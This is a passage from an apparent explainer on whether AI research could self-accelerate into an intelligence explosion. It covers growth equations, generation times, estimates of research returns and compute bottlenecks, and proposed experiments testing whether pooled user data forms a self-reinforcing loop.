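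In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reach the same threshold without assuming constant exponents. They calculate the percentage by which dA/dt rises when A rises by 1%, adding up every path by which A affects its own growth. In Jones's model, the direct path contributes 1 − β. In the path through AI researchers, efficiency raises capability, which raises research output. Suppose 1% more efficiency brings 0.5% more capability, and 1% more capability brings 0.8% more research. This path then contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the direct path contributes 0.5, the total is 0.9, which is below 1, so A's growth rate falls over time.

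The feedback loop can weaken in a way that the simpler derivation leaves out because it doesn't separate capability from efficiency. A company might keep finding ways to train the same kind of model with less compute, while its models became little better at research. Efficiency gains would then stop feeding back into further research progress.

### Faster than exponential, but never vertical

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, any growth faster than exponential leads to a vertical asymptote. Ord showed in August 2026 that this happens because the equation makes the growth rate a power of A, and that it isn't true of feedback in general.

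He replaces kA^p with any function f(A) that stays positive. The time A takes to rise by a tiny amount is the size of the rise divided by the speed, or dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

*t\* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity*.

The curve becomes vertical at t\* if the total is finite, and never does if the total grows without limit. For dA/dt = A², starting from 1, the total is 1. For dA/dt = A, which gives exponential growth, the total is infinite.

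The equation dA/dt = kA log A lies between these two. With k = 0.693 a year again, natural logarithms and a starting value of 2, A squares every year, from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and it passes 4 billion in the fifth year. The percentage growth rate rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes any exponential. But the integral is infinite, so A has a finite value at every date.

Growth like this could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, perhaps because researchers benefit slightly from each other's findings. Ord admits that the case is narrow, since modest duplication or depletion of ideas would easily disrupt it. It is mainly useful as a warning that faster-than-exponential growth is not enough evidence of an asymptote. If a measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after,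 its growth would be faster than exponential, but the pattern would not produce an asymptote even if it continued forever.

The difference might hardly matter to anyone living through it, because a quantity that reaches 4 billion in five years would probably reach a physical limit long before anyone could tell which equation it was following.

### Why the length of each loop matters

The equations so far also assume that every improvement immediately helps with research. In practice, a company usually has to train and deploy a better system first. The gains therefore come in steps, and the speed of progress depends largely on the *generation time*, which is how long one cycle of improvement takes.

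Suppose each round of improvement doubles AI capability, and the rounds take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, each half as long as the last. Any number of rounds then takes less than 24 months in total, so capability passes every finite level before 24 months are up.

If every trip instead takes 12 months but the gains grow, A might double on the first trip, quadruple on the second, and rise 16-fold on the third and 256-fold on the fourth. It would reach 8 after two years and 32,768 after four. This growth is also faster than exponential, but it has no vertical asymptote, because only a finite number of trips fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

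Doubling times alone would look the same in both cases. With trips fixed at 12 months, A doubles every 12 months on average during the first trip, every 6 months during the second and every 3 months during the third. Ord therefore recommends measuring generation times separately and suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report them.

He proves that a loop with separate steps has a vertical asymptote only if the lengths of the trips add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. The condition on gains is easy to meet, since adding 1 to A on every trip is enough. The condition on time is much stricter. Suppose the nth trip takes 12/n months, so the first five take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months. The trips shrink towards zero, and about 12,000 fit into the first ten years. But their total length has no limit, so there is no asymptote even if every trip multiplies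 A a millionfold.

Li and colleagues found a similar result using a continuous equation. In their model, research labour depends on the level of AI some months earlier, while the difficulty of new ideas depends on the current level. Any fixed delay, however short, removes the asymptote for every value of r. With r = 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. The proof doesn't cover systems that also have an instant feedback channel.

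Eth and Davidson argue that generation times could keep shrinking if developers used part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later one is 10% shorter, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each is 25% shorter, the total is 8 months. But efficiency used to shorten runs isn't available for better models, so r also has to stay above 1 after accounting for this loss.

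A training delay could postpone an explosion without preventing it if training runs kept getting shorter, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

He therefore sketches a path with several phases. Growth begins as an exponential at the pace of human research, then accelerates as AI shortens the loop. Once the loop reaches its minimum length, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and later it levels off. If A doubles on each trip around the loop, and the trips shrink from 12 months to 6 and then stay at 3, growth rises from twofold to sixteenfold a year and stops accelerating. Change can thus be very fast even without an asymptote.

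### What the equations leave out

When A stands for efficiency, the equations describe only a labour explosion, in which copies of an AI researcher multiply without becoming more intelligent. Ord regards this as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more productive. But he acknowledges that the equations don't model Good's subject, a machine that designs a more intelligent one.

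Eth and Davidson count a new ability as one doubling of software if it raises AI's research output as much as doubling AI's efficiency would. This puts gains in intelligence and efficiency on one scale. But r depends on how often such abilities appear and how quickly they get harder to find, neither of which can be learned from the definition.

Ability also might not grow without limit even if efficiency does. Ord suggests that performance on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically might level off, no matter how much computation a system could use.

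The choice of scale, which made the evidence from chess ambiguous, also affects whether growth counts as "faster than exponential". An asymptote is less sensitive to scale, because if A goes to infinity then so does its logarithm. But some scales can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. If an AI makes one mistake in 100 tasks, then one in 1,000, then one in 10,000, the average number of tasks between mistakes grows tenfold each time and could go to infinity, while the success rate only rises from 99% towards 100%. Ord sees a similar weakness in the time horizon, a measure published by the evaluation organisation METR of how long a task AI systems can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on that kind of task, and an AI could achieve it while still lacking creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

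The equations usually treat λ and β as constants too. Eth and Davidson point out that r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the best that the hardware allows, though nobody knows how far away that is. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the strength of the loop to change, so an acceleration may not last. Ord goes further and argues that unless we know the shape of f(A), measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an asymptote. A measured exponent above 1 is good evidence that progress is accelerating now, but much weaker evidence about what happens after A has grown another thousandfold.

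Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which uses the same version of Jones's model, notes that the model counts only thinking as an input to research. Experiments also need compute, and if they can't be run with less of it as software improves, the model makes an explosion look too likely. But the model also keeps the total stock of compute constant, which Epoch AI calls conservative because more chips would add AI researchers on top of the gains from software.

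The equations also leave out chance. Li and colleagues replaced smooth growth with separate discoveries that arrive at random times, more often as A rises. As an illustration, not a forecast, they set p at 1.39 and started from a pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. Smooth growth would become vertical after 16.7 months. If each discovery improves AI by 1%, the date falls between 15.5 and 17.9 months in 90% of cases. If each discovery doubles A, the range widens to between 10 and 32 months, and if each brings a tenfold gain, to between 7 and 57. Even for an observer who knew p exactly, the uncertainty would stay the same in proportion to the expected time left as the date approached.

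## Estimates of whether AI research pays back enough to accelerate

Once AI systems do all the research, progress accelerates in the simple growth models if r, the returns to research, is above 1. Researchers can estimate r from a period of steady progress by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every year while research effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

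Eth and Davidson (2025) used this method to compare how quickly efficiency had doubled in different areas of AI with how quickly research inputs had grown, and put r between 1 and 4. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares this with other researchers' estimates. Erdil and colleagues found 0.83 for computer chess, which would mean progress slows down. Davidson and Houlden found 1.2 for computer vision, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Ho and Whitfill found 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

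Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

### Why the estimates of r disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as research effort. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That means efficiency grew at a continuous rate of 0.99 a year, where 0.69 would mean doubling every year. Dividing this rate by the growth rate of research effort gives r. OpenAI's staff has grown at 0.85 a year since late 2022, which would make r about 1.2. If experiment compute also counts as research effort, effort has grown at about 1.15 a year and r falls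 to 0.86. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year, which would make r 4.8.

None of these choices is clearly right. The efficiency record covers eleven years of work by the whole field, but the OpenAI figure covers only one company during a hiring boom, and the sector-wide figure includes many people who had little to do with improving language models.

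Efficiency is just as hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from a threefold gain per year for pretraining to a tenfold gain for all stages of training combined. If research effort triples each year, r is 1 under the threefold estimate and 2.1 under the tenfold estimate. Some of the gain may come from better data. Filtering poor text out of the pretraining data seems to help only once, whereas AI systems might keep producing new tasks for reinforcement learning.

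Many improvements also work best in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6. In a software intelligence explosion the number of chips stops growing, so past progress might be a poor guide to future progress. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to get larger. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

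### Capability and efficiency as separate limits

Using a single r also assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, points out that under that assumption, some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's model therefore divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is the output AI produces on those tasks per unit of inference compute. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency. The tasks are partly complements, so plenty of output on one only partly makes up for a shortage on another.

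Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers, AI can do half the tasks, and the humans all move to the other half. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well tasks substitute for each other, the company can do at most 5.9 times as much research as the humans could alone, even with unlimited AI labour. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, this limit rises to about 370 times. But if the company's chips can run the equivalent of only 5,000 researchers, its total workforce can't exceed the equivalent of 6,000 researchers, six times the human workforce, however many tasks AI can do.

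Tadepalli shows that an explosion requires AI labour and the ceiling set by human-only tasks each to more than double whenever cumulative research effort doubles. The number of times AI labour doubles is called the *efficiency returns*, and the number of times the ceiling doubles is called the *capability returns*, so both must be above 1. Both kinds of gain are needed because efficiency gains alone add work on tasks that no longer limit progress, while capability gains alone spread the same AI workforce over more tasks.

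Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, by dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by staff growth of 0.86. The efficiency growth figure is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate of 1.17 a year, based on the fall in the price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a graduate-level science test, after removing the effect of better hardware. The other three estimates, from training records, are 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09. The last is Gundlach's figure for gains that don't depend on scale.

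The price data alone would give efficiency returns of 1.36, and the lowest estimate alone would give 0.1. The combined estimate of 1.07 is just above the threshold, but that result depends as much on the choice of weights as on any measurement.

The capability returns are much higher, at 3.45, but the interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. No public list of AI research tasks shows which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli infers the share of tasks AI can do from METR's time horizon, defined here as the length of task that AI completes half the time. This time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software and the rest to larger training runs. The growth from larger training runs would stop if the stock of chips were fixed.

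Tadepalli then converts a longer horizon into a larger share of automated work, using 96 test tasks that METR had timed skilled people completing. The amount of work falls steeply enough as tasks get longer that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to humans. Together, these figures imply that each doubling of research effort raises the ceiling set by human-only tasks about elevenfold.

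This is a clever way to measure something nobody has recorded, but it depends on very few tasks. Only 15 of the 96 are longer than four hours, the cut-off Tadepalli uses to fit the pattern. With a cut-off of one hour, each doubling of the horizon would automate about 30% of the remaining work, and the capability returns would fall to about 1.4. The tasks also have automatic scoring and a clear scope, unlike much real research. A task's length may be a poor predictor of whether AI can do it if the hard part is deciding what to try.

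Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain input from a range. Progress exploded in 49% of them. Efficiency alone improved too slowly for an explosion in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. The median capability returns were 2.01, well below the central estimate of 3.45, because the ranges for some inputs extend further down than up.

Tadepalli emphasises that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The simulations are more useful for showing which input is most worth measuring. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the other five inputs would remove 24% between them. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth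 with the fastest.

The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so it may overstate how easily an explosion could happen. It may also understate this, because it never reaches full automation and treats an AI with better research judgement than any human as merely an efficient one.

### Whether better thinking can replace more experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company suddenly gained a million AI researchers but no additional chips for experiments, many of the researchers might have nothing useful to do. This is probably the most serious objection to a software intelligence explosion, because it applies even if AI can do every research task.

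The objection depends on whether researchers can make up for fewer experiments by choosing and designing them better, which would make labour a *substitute* for compute. If every promising idea instead needs its own large test, the two are *complements*, and extra researchers would have to wait for compute.

Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, it is the percentage by which a company increases its compute per worker. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what different values imply with a fixed stock of chips:

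- Above 1, AI labour can keep adding to research, and an explosion requires r to be above 1, as in the simpler models.
- At exactly 1, only labour's share of research counts. If labour makes up a third of research spending, r has to be above 3.
- Below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling. An explosion then requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. A fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion under that condition too.

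The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was estimated from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, so compute and labour looked like strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced the amount of compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, because frontier models keep getting larger and tests on small models may reveal little about huge ones. The elasticity was now −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

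A simplified example shows how the same history can support both conclusions. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper, frontier training runs become a hundred times larger, and a company uses a hundred times more compute for research while keeping the same staff at the same wages. The elasticity is 2 if research input is measured in compute, because the company used a hundred times as much when the price fell tenfold. But each frontier-sized experiment now costs ten times more, and the company still runs the same number per employee, so measuring the input in experiments gives an elasticity of zero.

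The data are too weak to show which definition is right. Whitfill and Wu had one report on how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, and assumed that every company spent a third as much on research as on training in every year. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments each company can run, so only changes in staff numbers can affect experiments per employee. They acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

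The more optimistic result is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49, with a large margin of error.

The main question is therefore how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that developers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, and that more research might improve these methods. If AI systems became steadily better at such extrapolation, each chip would yield more useful evidence, and the ceiling would rise. But if some problems appear only at full scale, better experimental design could not replace large runs. The company data can't settle the question. An experiment that gave research teams different amounts of labour and compute would provide much better evidence,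 though Cunningham and colleagues point out that it would be expensive.

### Training time

Even a company with enough chips has to wait for training to finish, and none of the estimates of r include this delay. At the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues calculate, more than two and a half years of today's progress would have to happen during a single three-month training run. To keep up that pace, either each new model would have to be an enormous advance on the last, or most of the improvement would have to come from something faster than a full training run.

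Besides shortening training runs, developers could keep improving the same model with further training after pretraining, as Chan and colleagues suggest. Some improvements, such as faster code for running an existing model, need no new training. But nobody has direct evidence of how much these methods can help. Given Ord's result on generation times, training time is a strong objection to unlimited growth but a weaker one to a large temporary acceleration, because cutting a three-month loop to three weeks would already be a large speedup.

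### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues take the more direct approach of asking how much an improvement in AI capability currently adds to research, and whether that is enough for the loop to sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Past models suggest that doubling training compute, or equivalently doubling algorithmic efficiency, adds about 4.5 points. They also assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so the return to research is 1. For the loop to accelerate, those 4.5 points must more than double research effort, which works out to about 15% more effort per point.

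The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI assistance. Anthropic staff later reported that a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, a little over half of what the loop needs.

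Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from staff judging their own productivity. It also measures human work, which is only one input to research. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. If the whole gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the effect is growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

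Whitfill and Cunningham describe the calculation as "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), and call it a first draft. They are least sure about how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models improve. They see several possible bottlenecks but no overwhelming evidence for any of them, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues and concludes that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He argues that the real gains in research are much smaller than the impressive figures for AI's work, and that companies need exponentially more resources just to maintain the current pace.

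The model can produce a gap this large if human labour is a small enough part of research. Suppose labour is a third of research inputs and chips are most of the rest. Making people four times as productive then raises total research effort by about 59%, or 3% per index point, which is a fifth of the threshold. Making them twice as productive, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, raises it by about 1.5% per point, a tenth of the threshold.

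This is a good reason to doubt that today's loop is close to runaway progress. It is less convincing as a forecast because the value of automation can rise sharply when few human tasks remain, as in Tadepalli's model. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

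Crossing the threshold might still bring only a temporary burst. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if AI can improve only one of two necessary parts of a training method, the other part becomes the bottleneck. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. On the other hand, progress could accelerate more than their calculation suggests, because it leaves out the money that better AI brings in, which companies can spend on more chips and data.

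### The estimates compared

Most of the growth rates behind these estimates describe the years before 2026, when AI did only a small share of the research.

| Estimate | Data | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Efficiency and research inputs in several areas of AI | AI does all the research | r from 1 to 4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | Returns in chess resemble those in AI research | r = 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12) |
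| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | Returns in vision resemble those in AI research generally | r = 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Past returns continue after automation | r = 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Past returns continue after automation | r = 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) |
| Tadepalli, efficiency | Prices for running models, training records and staff growth | Compute for experiments is not a limit | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) |
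| Tadepalli, capability | METR's time horizons and 96 timed tasks | A task's length determines whether AI can do it | 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22) |
| Tadepalli, combined | 200,000 simulations | The input ranges reflect the real uncertainty | 49% explode |
| Whitfill and Wu, total compute | Four companies, 2014 to 2024 | Small experiments remain useful as models grow | Elasticity of 2.58, so an explosion is possible |
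| Whitfill and Wu, frontier experiments | The same companies and years | Experiments must grow with the largest models | Elasticity of −0.10, so compute probably prevents an explosion |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Capability scores, growth in research inputs and a staff survey | Return to research is 1, and reported productivity stands for research effort | 9% more research per index point, with 15% needed |
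| Naam | Current data applied to the model by Cunningham and colleagues | The loop stays about as strong as current data suggest | 5 to 10 times too weak |

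## How to test whether pooled data forms a self-reinforcing loop

A car maker records driving from every car it has sold, trains one driving system on all the recordings, and sends the improved system to the whole fleet. If better driving sells more cars, those cars record more driving, and the system improves again. The same argument applies to a search engine that learns from every query and to an AI assistant that learns from every user. In each case, the company with the most data is expected to pull away from its rivals.

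### The claim and its critics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies the argument to AI as a whole. His *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which copies of one model do different jobs throughout the economy and bring what they learn back to a central model. Patel expects this to drive progress beyond human-level AI more than AI-written code or better chips will. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he adds that the best model will attract harder and more useful work, get more feedback from it, and so become smarter still. A company that kept its best model private for four months would miss four months of this learning.

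Pooled experience could also remove one of the limits on an intelligence explosion that Ord lists. Existing training data lack much of the unwritten knowledge that people pick up on the job, so even a very intelligent system might be unable to learn some skills. Deployment is an obvious source of that knowledge.

Patel's scenario requires *continual learning*, in which a model keeps updating its weights as it works. The news site Transformer, in *Teaching AI to learn*, called the lack of it one of the biggest remaining obstacles to general-purpose models. Companies would also have to merge what millions of copies learned, which Patel thinks may be harder than updating one customer's copy.

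Economists describe a more general loop, in which more users bring larger datasets, which improve the algorithms and attract more users. *AI and the Economy* (2026) calls this a "virtuous cycle". *Structural Dissolution* (2026) goes further and claims that data in such a loop have increasing returns, because each additional piece improves every future interaction. But that reasoning confuses how many people benefit from an improvement with how large the improvement is. An improvement that saves each user a minute a day is worth a thousand times more with a thousand times as many users. It doesn't follow that the millionth record will improve the algorithms as much as the first thousand did.

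The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright have modelled the competition in detail. Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge* quotes Hagiu calling the belief in an unbeatable data advantage "usually wrong". Patel also has doubts, because the first thousand AI consultants might each learn a great deal on the job, the next thousand less, and the millionth perhaps nothing new. Patel adds that earlier supposed data advantages have done little to reduce competition between AI companies.

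### More data or better learning

A system can collect more data without learning more from it. The original coin predictor ignored the order of the tosses, and its loss stayed at 0.64 however many tosses it saw. Its successor reached a loss of 0.01 with the same data.

On a graph of error against data, more data moves a system along its curve, while a better learning procedure lowers or steepens the curve. A product could improve every year for either reason or both. If a company doubles its data and replaces its learning procedure in the same year, you can't tell from the fall in error alone how much each contributed.

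### The elasticity condition

Let D be the amount of useful data in the pool. Some error will remain however much data the company collects. The rest, the *reducible error*, typically falls as a power of the amount of data:

*reducible error = D^(−b)*

Define quality, Q, as the reciprocal of reducible error, so *Q = D^b*. The exponent b is then an *elasticity*: 1% more data raises quality by about b%. Let g be the elasticity of the next link, so that 1% higher quality raises the inflow of new data by about g%. With c as a constant that sets the starting pace,

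*dD/dt = cQ^g = cD^(bg)*.

This is the growth equation from before with p = bg, so data grow faster than exponentially only if bg is above 1.

With b = 0.1, doubling the data cuts reducible error by 6.7%, which raises quality by 7.2%. Just to keep the data doubling at a steady rate, this 7.2% improvement would have to double the inflow, so acceleration requires g to be above 10. With b = 0.28, doubling the data cuts reducible error by 17.6% and g has to be above 3.6. The table gives the change in the time each new doubling of data takes, compared with the one before:

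| Response of data inflow to quality (g) | b = 0.1 | b = 0.28 | b = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% longer | 100% longer | 100% longer |
| 1 | 87% longer | 65% longer | 35% longer |
| 2 | 74% longer | 36% longer | 9% shorter |
| 5 | 41% longer | 24% shorter | 72% shorter |
| 12 | 13% shorter | 81% shorter | 98% shorter |

If g is zero, data arrive at a constant rate and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. A loop with g = 1 also slows down, but less than this, and it might still be very profitable.

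The product bg is the percentage by which the inflow rises when the pool grows by 1%. Unlike many measures of AI progress, it doesn't depend on the scale used for quality. If someone defined quality as the square of Q, b would double and g would halve, so bg would stay the same.

Even a loop with bg above 1 may not lead to unlimited ability. Q goes to infinity when reducible error reaches zero, but at that point the original coin predictor would still have a loss of 0.64. The loop would very quickly bring the system to the limit of its learning procedure, where improvement would stop.

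### Where the exponents come from

The value 0.1 is rounded from 0.095, which Kaplan and colleagues reported for language models in 2020, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). The value 0.28 comes from the "Chinchilla" scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues (2022). *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that this law divides the loss into a part that no model can remove, a part due to limited model size, and a part due to limited data. Only the last part falls as D^(−b). The 2020 law applies to the whole loss, with no floor, which is one reason its exponent is smaller.

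*Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) gives a newer and much higher estimate of b, about 0.57, based on models trained on measurements from about 200 million biological cells. If that figure applied to a commercial product, doubling the data would cut reducible error by a third, and g would only have to exceed 1.75.

There is little reason to expect b to have the same value everywhere. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent for language from two statistics of the text: how quickly the next word becomes easier to guess as the context gets longer, and how quickly the correlation between words fades with distance. These statistics are different for driving records and customer complaints. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local fits because different experiments give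 different slopes. None of these exponents comes from pooled customer data, so anyone applying the condition to a particular company has to measure b there.

### Test 1: does more data help?

Researchers can train the same learning procedure on random samples of the pool, such as a sixteenth, an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of it. They can then measure each model's error on cases that none of them has seen, and estimate b from how steeply the error falls as the samples grow. The last few doublings matter most, because a company that already has a billion records wants to know what the second billion will add.

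If the model is too small, b will look too low because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, more data mostly repeat patterns that the model can't fully represent. Testing several model sizes at each amount of data addresses this problem. The mix of data matters too. In particle physics, *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) found that a different pretraining mix changed the best balance between model size and data. So if the larger samples also contain better or more varied records, the resulting gains will be wrongly attributed to the amount of data.

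The test cases also need care, because a recommendation system influences what people click, and those clicks become its training data. In simulations from *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), this cycle made users behave more alike and left them worse off. A system could therefore get better at predicting clicks while getting worse at helping people. To avoid rewarding this, experimenters could collect test cases from users who saw randomly chosen recommendations.

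If error stops falling well before the samples are as large as the full pool, and larger models don't change this, the claim fails at its first step.

### Test 2: does improvement bring more useful data?

A company can test for the loop by giving some cities a better version of its product and others a worse one, chosen at random, with the same price and advertising, and comparing how much useful data each group produces. A good measure of useful data is how much a month of new data from each group reduces the error of a standard model. Counting gigabytes would be misleading, because a thousand more hours on an empty motorway may not improve a driving system at all. If quality is 10% higher in one group and its inflow of useful data is 20% higher, g is about 1.9.

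Randomising individual users is easier but less reliable. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that users of a social network affect one another, so a comparison between two groups can mix the direct effect of a change with effects that spread from person to person. A small trial can also miss the loop. *TransAct* (2023) reports that a new ranking model at Pinterest improved results more at full deployment than in the online experiment. Users clicked and saved more in response to better recommendations, and retraining on this behaviour improved the recommendations again. The trial therefore must be large and long enough to include several rounds of retraining.

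Competition could make g much larger. If customers can easily switch, even a small lead in quality might bring a company most of the market, along with its data. *Competing Bandits* (2020) argues that people who cite diminishing returns to data overlook this effect because they consider a company learning on its own. An experiment by a company without rivals would also miss it.

Large services can also attract users for reasons unrelated to learning from data. People join a telephone network, for example, because their friends are on it. Pruefer and Schottmueller (2021) distinguish this direct network effect from effects driven by data. Experimenters could separate the two by varying quality while keeping the number of existing users the same.

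In some markets g might even be negative. *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI* (2025) models an AI that learns from questions people post on a public forum, where people who get their answers from the AI stop posting. *Market Design for AI* (2026) describes a related "curse of precision". As a model improves, ordinary writers rely on it more, so their work adds less that is new. The AI company then pays less for content, original writers leave, and the model loses the fresh material it needs.

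The claim that pooled data forms a self-reinforcing loop fails if the better product doesn't gain a larger amount of useful data than the worse one, even if the better product attracts more customers.

### Test 3: is the product of the two elasticities above 1?

With b = 0.28 from the first test and g = 1.9 from the second, bg is 0.53. Doubling the pool would raise the inflow by about 45%, less than half of the 100% needed. Both estimates have to cover the same range of quality and use the same definition of useful data, so an exponent from a laboratory can't simply be multiplied by a customer response from a new app.

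A company could test this directly by training otherwise identical products on different amounts of past data, releasing them in randomly chosen markets, and recording how much new data each one brings in. This would estimate bg in one step. Plotting the company's data over time would not isolate bg, because advertising, falling prices and wider internet access also bring in data.

Whether the loop reinforces itself can also depend on the firm's stage of growth. In *A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026), the loop can have increasing returns while data are scarce. A firm with little data makes poor products, sells few of them, and so collects little data. Once it escapes this trap, it can grow quickly until diminishing returns set in. A start-up might therefore measure bg above 1 and wrongly assume it will stay there.

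Data also go out of date. If a share δ becomes useless each year, the equation becomes

*dD/dt = cD^(bg) − δD*.

Suppose a company's inflow starts at one unit a year and it loses 30% of its data each year, roughly the rate at which accounting rules write data off, according to Farboodi and Veldkamp. With no loop, the pool levels off at 3.3 units. With bg = 0.53, it levels off at about 13, so the loop roughly quadruples the final pool but doesn't produce lasting growth. The real rate of loss varies widely. For example, records of people's tastes stay useful much longer than records of stock-market orders.

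If every plausible value of bg is below 1, the data loop can't sustain accelerating growth by itself. An estimate above 1 is evidence for acceleration only over the range of data the experiment covered.

### Test 4: do the gains persist with compute, staff and market size fixed?

Successful companies buy more chips, hire more researchers and enter new countries, and any of these could explain their growth. An experiment could isolate the data loop by running it for several rounds with the training budget, staff, learning procedure and number of potential customers all held fixed. A comparison group would work under the same conditions but keep training on the original data.

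Fixing compute is a severe restriction, because training compute is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data. With the same compute, a company that trains on twice as much data in a single pass has to halve the size of its model, though it could still gain by choosing the most useful records from a larger pool. Market size also limits growth, since a company with 5% of the customers can increase their number at most twentyfold, or by a little over four doublings. It could win the whole market without improving faster and faster. The test should keep the number of potential customers fixed but let them find new uses for the product, since Patel's argument depends on AI taking on more kinds of work.

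*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) shows how much these restrictions matter. In its model, machines produce data as they work, and their productivity rises as D^η, with η below 1. Data inflow equals output, so g is 1 and bg equals η. With a fixed stock of machines and chips, growth slows. But if the economy can invest output in more machines and chips, output reaches infinity in a finite time, even with steeply diminishing returns to data.

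A simplified version shows why. If a constant share of output pays for machines that never wear out, their number grows in proportion to the accumulated data, D. Output is the number of machines times productivity, so it is proportional to D × D^η, and the exponent rises from η to 1 + η. The result assumes that data never go out of date and that productivity is the reciprocal of a model's loss, which Farboodi and colleagues call a "substantial" assumption.

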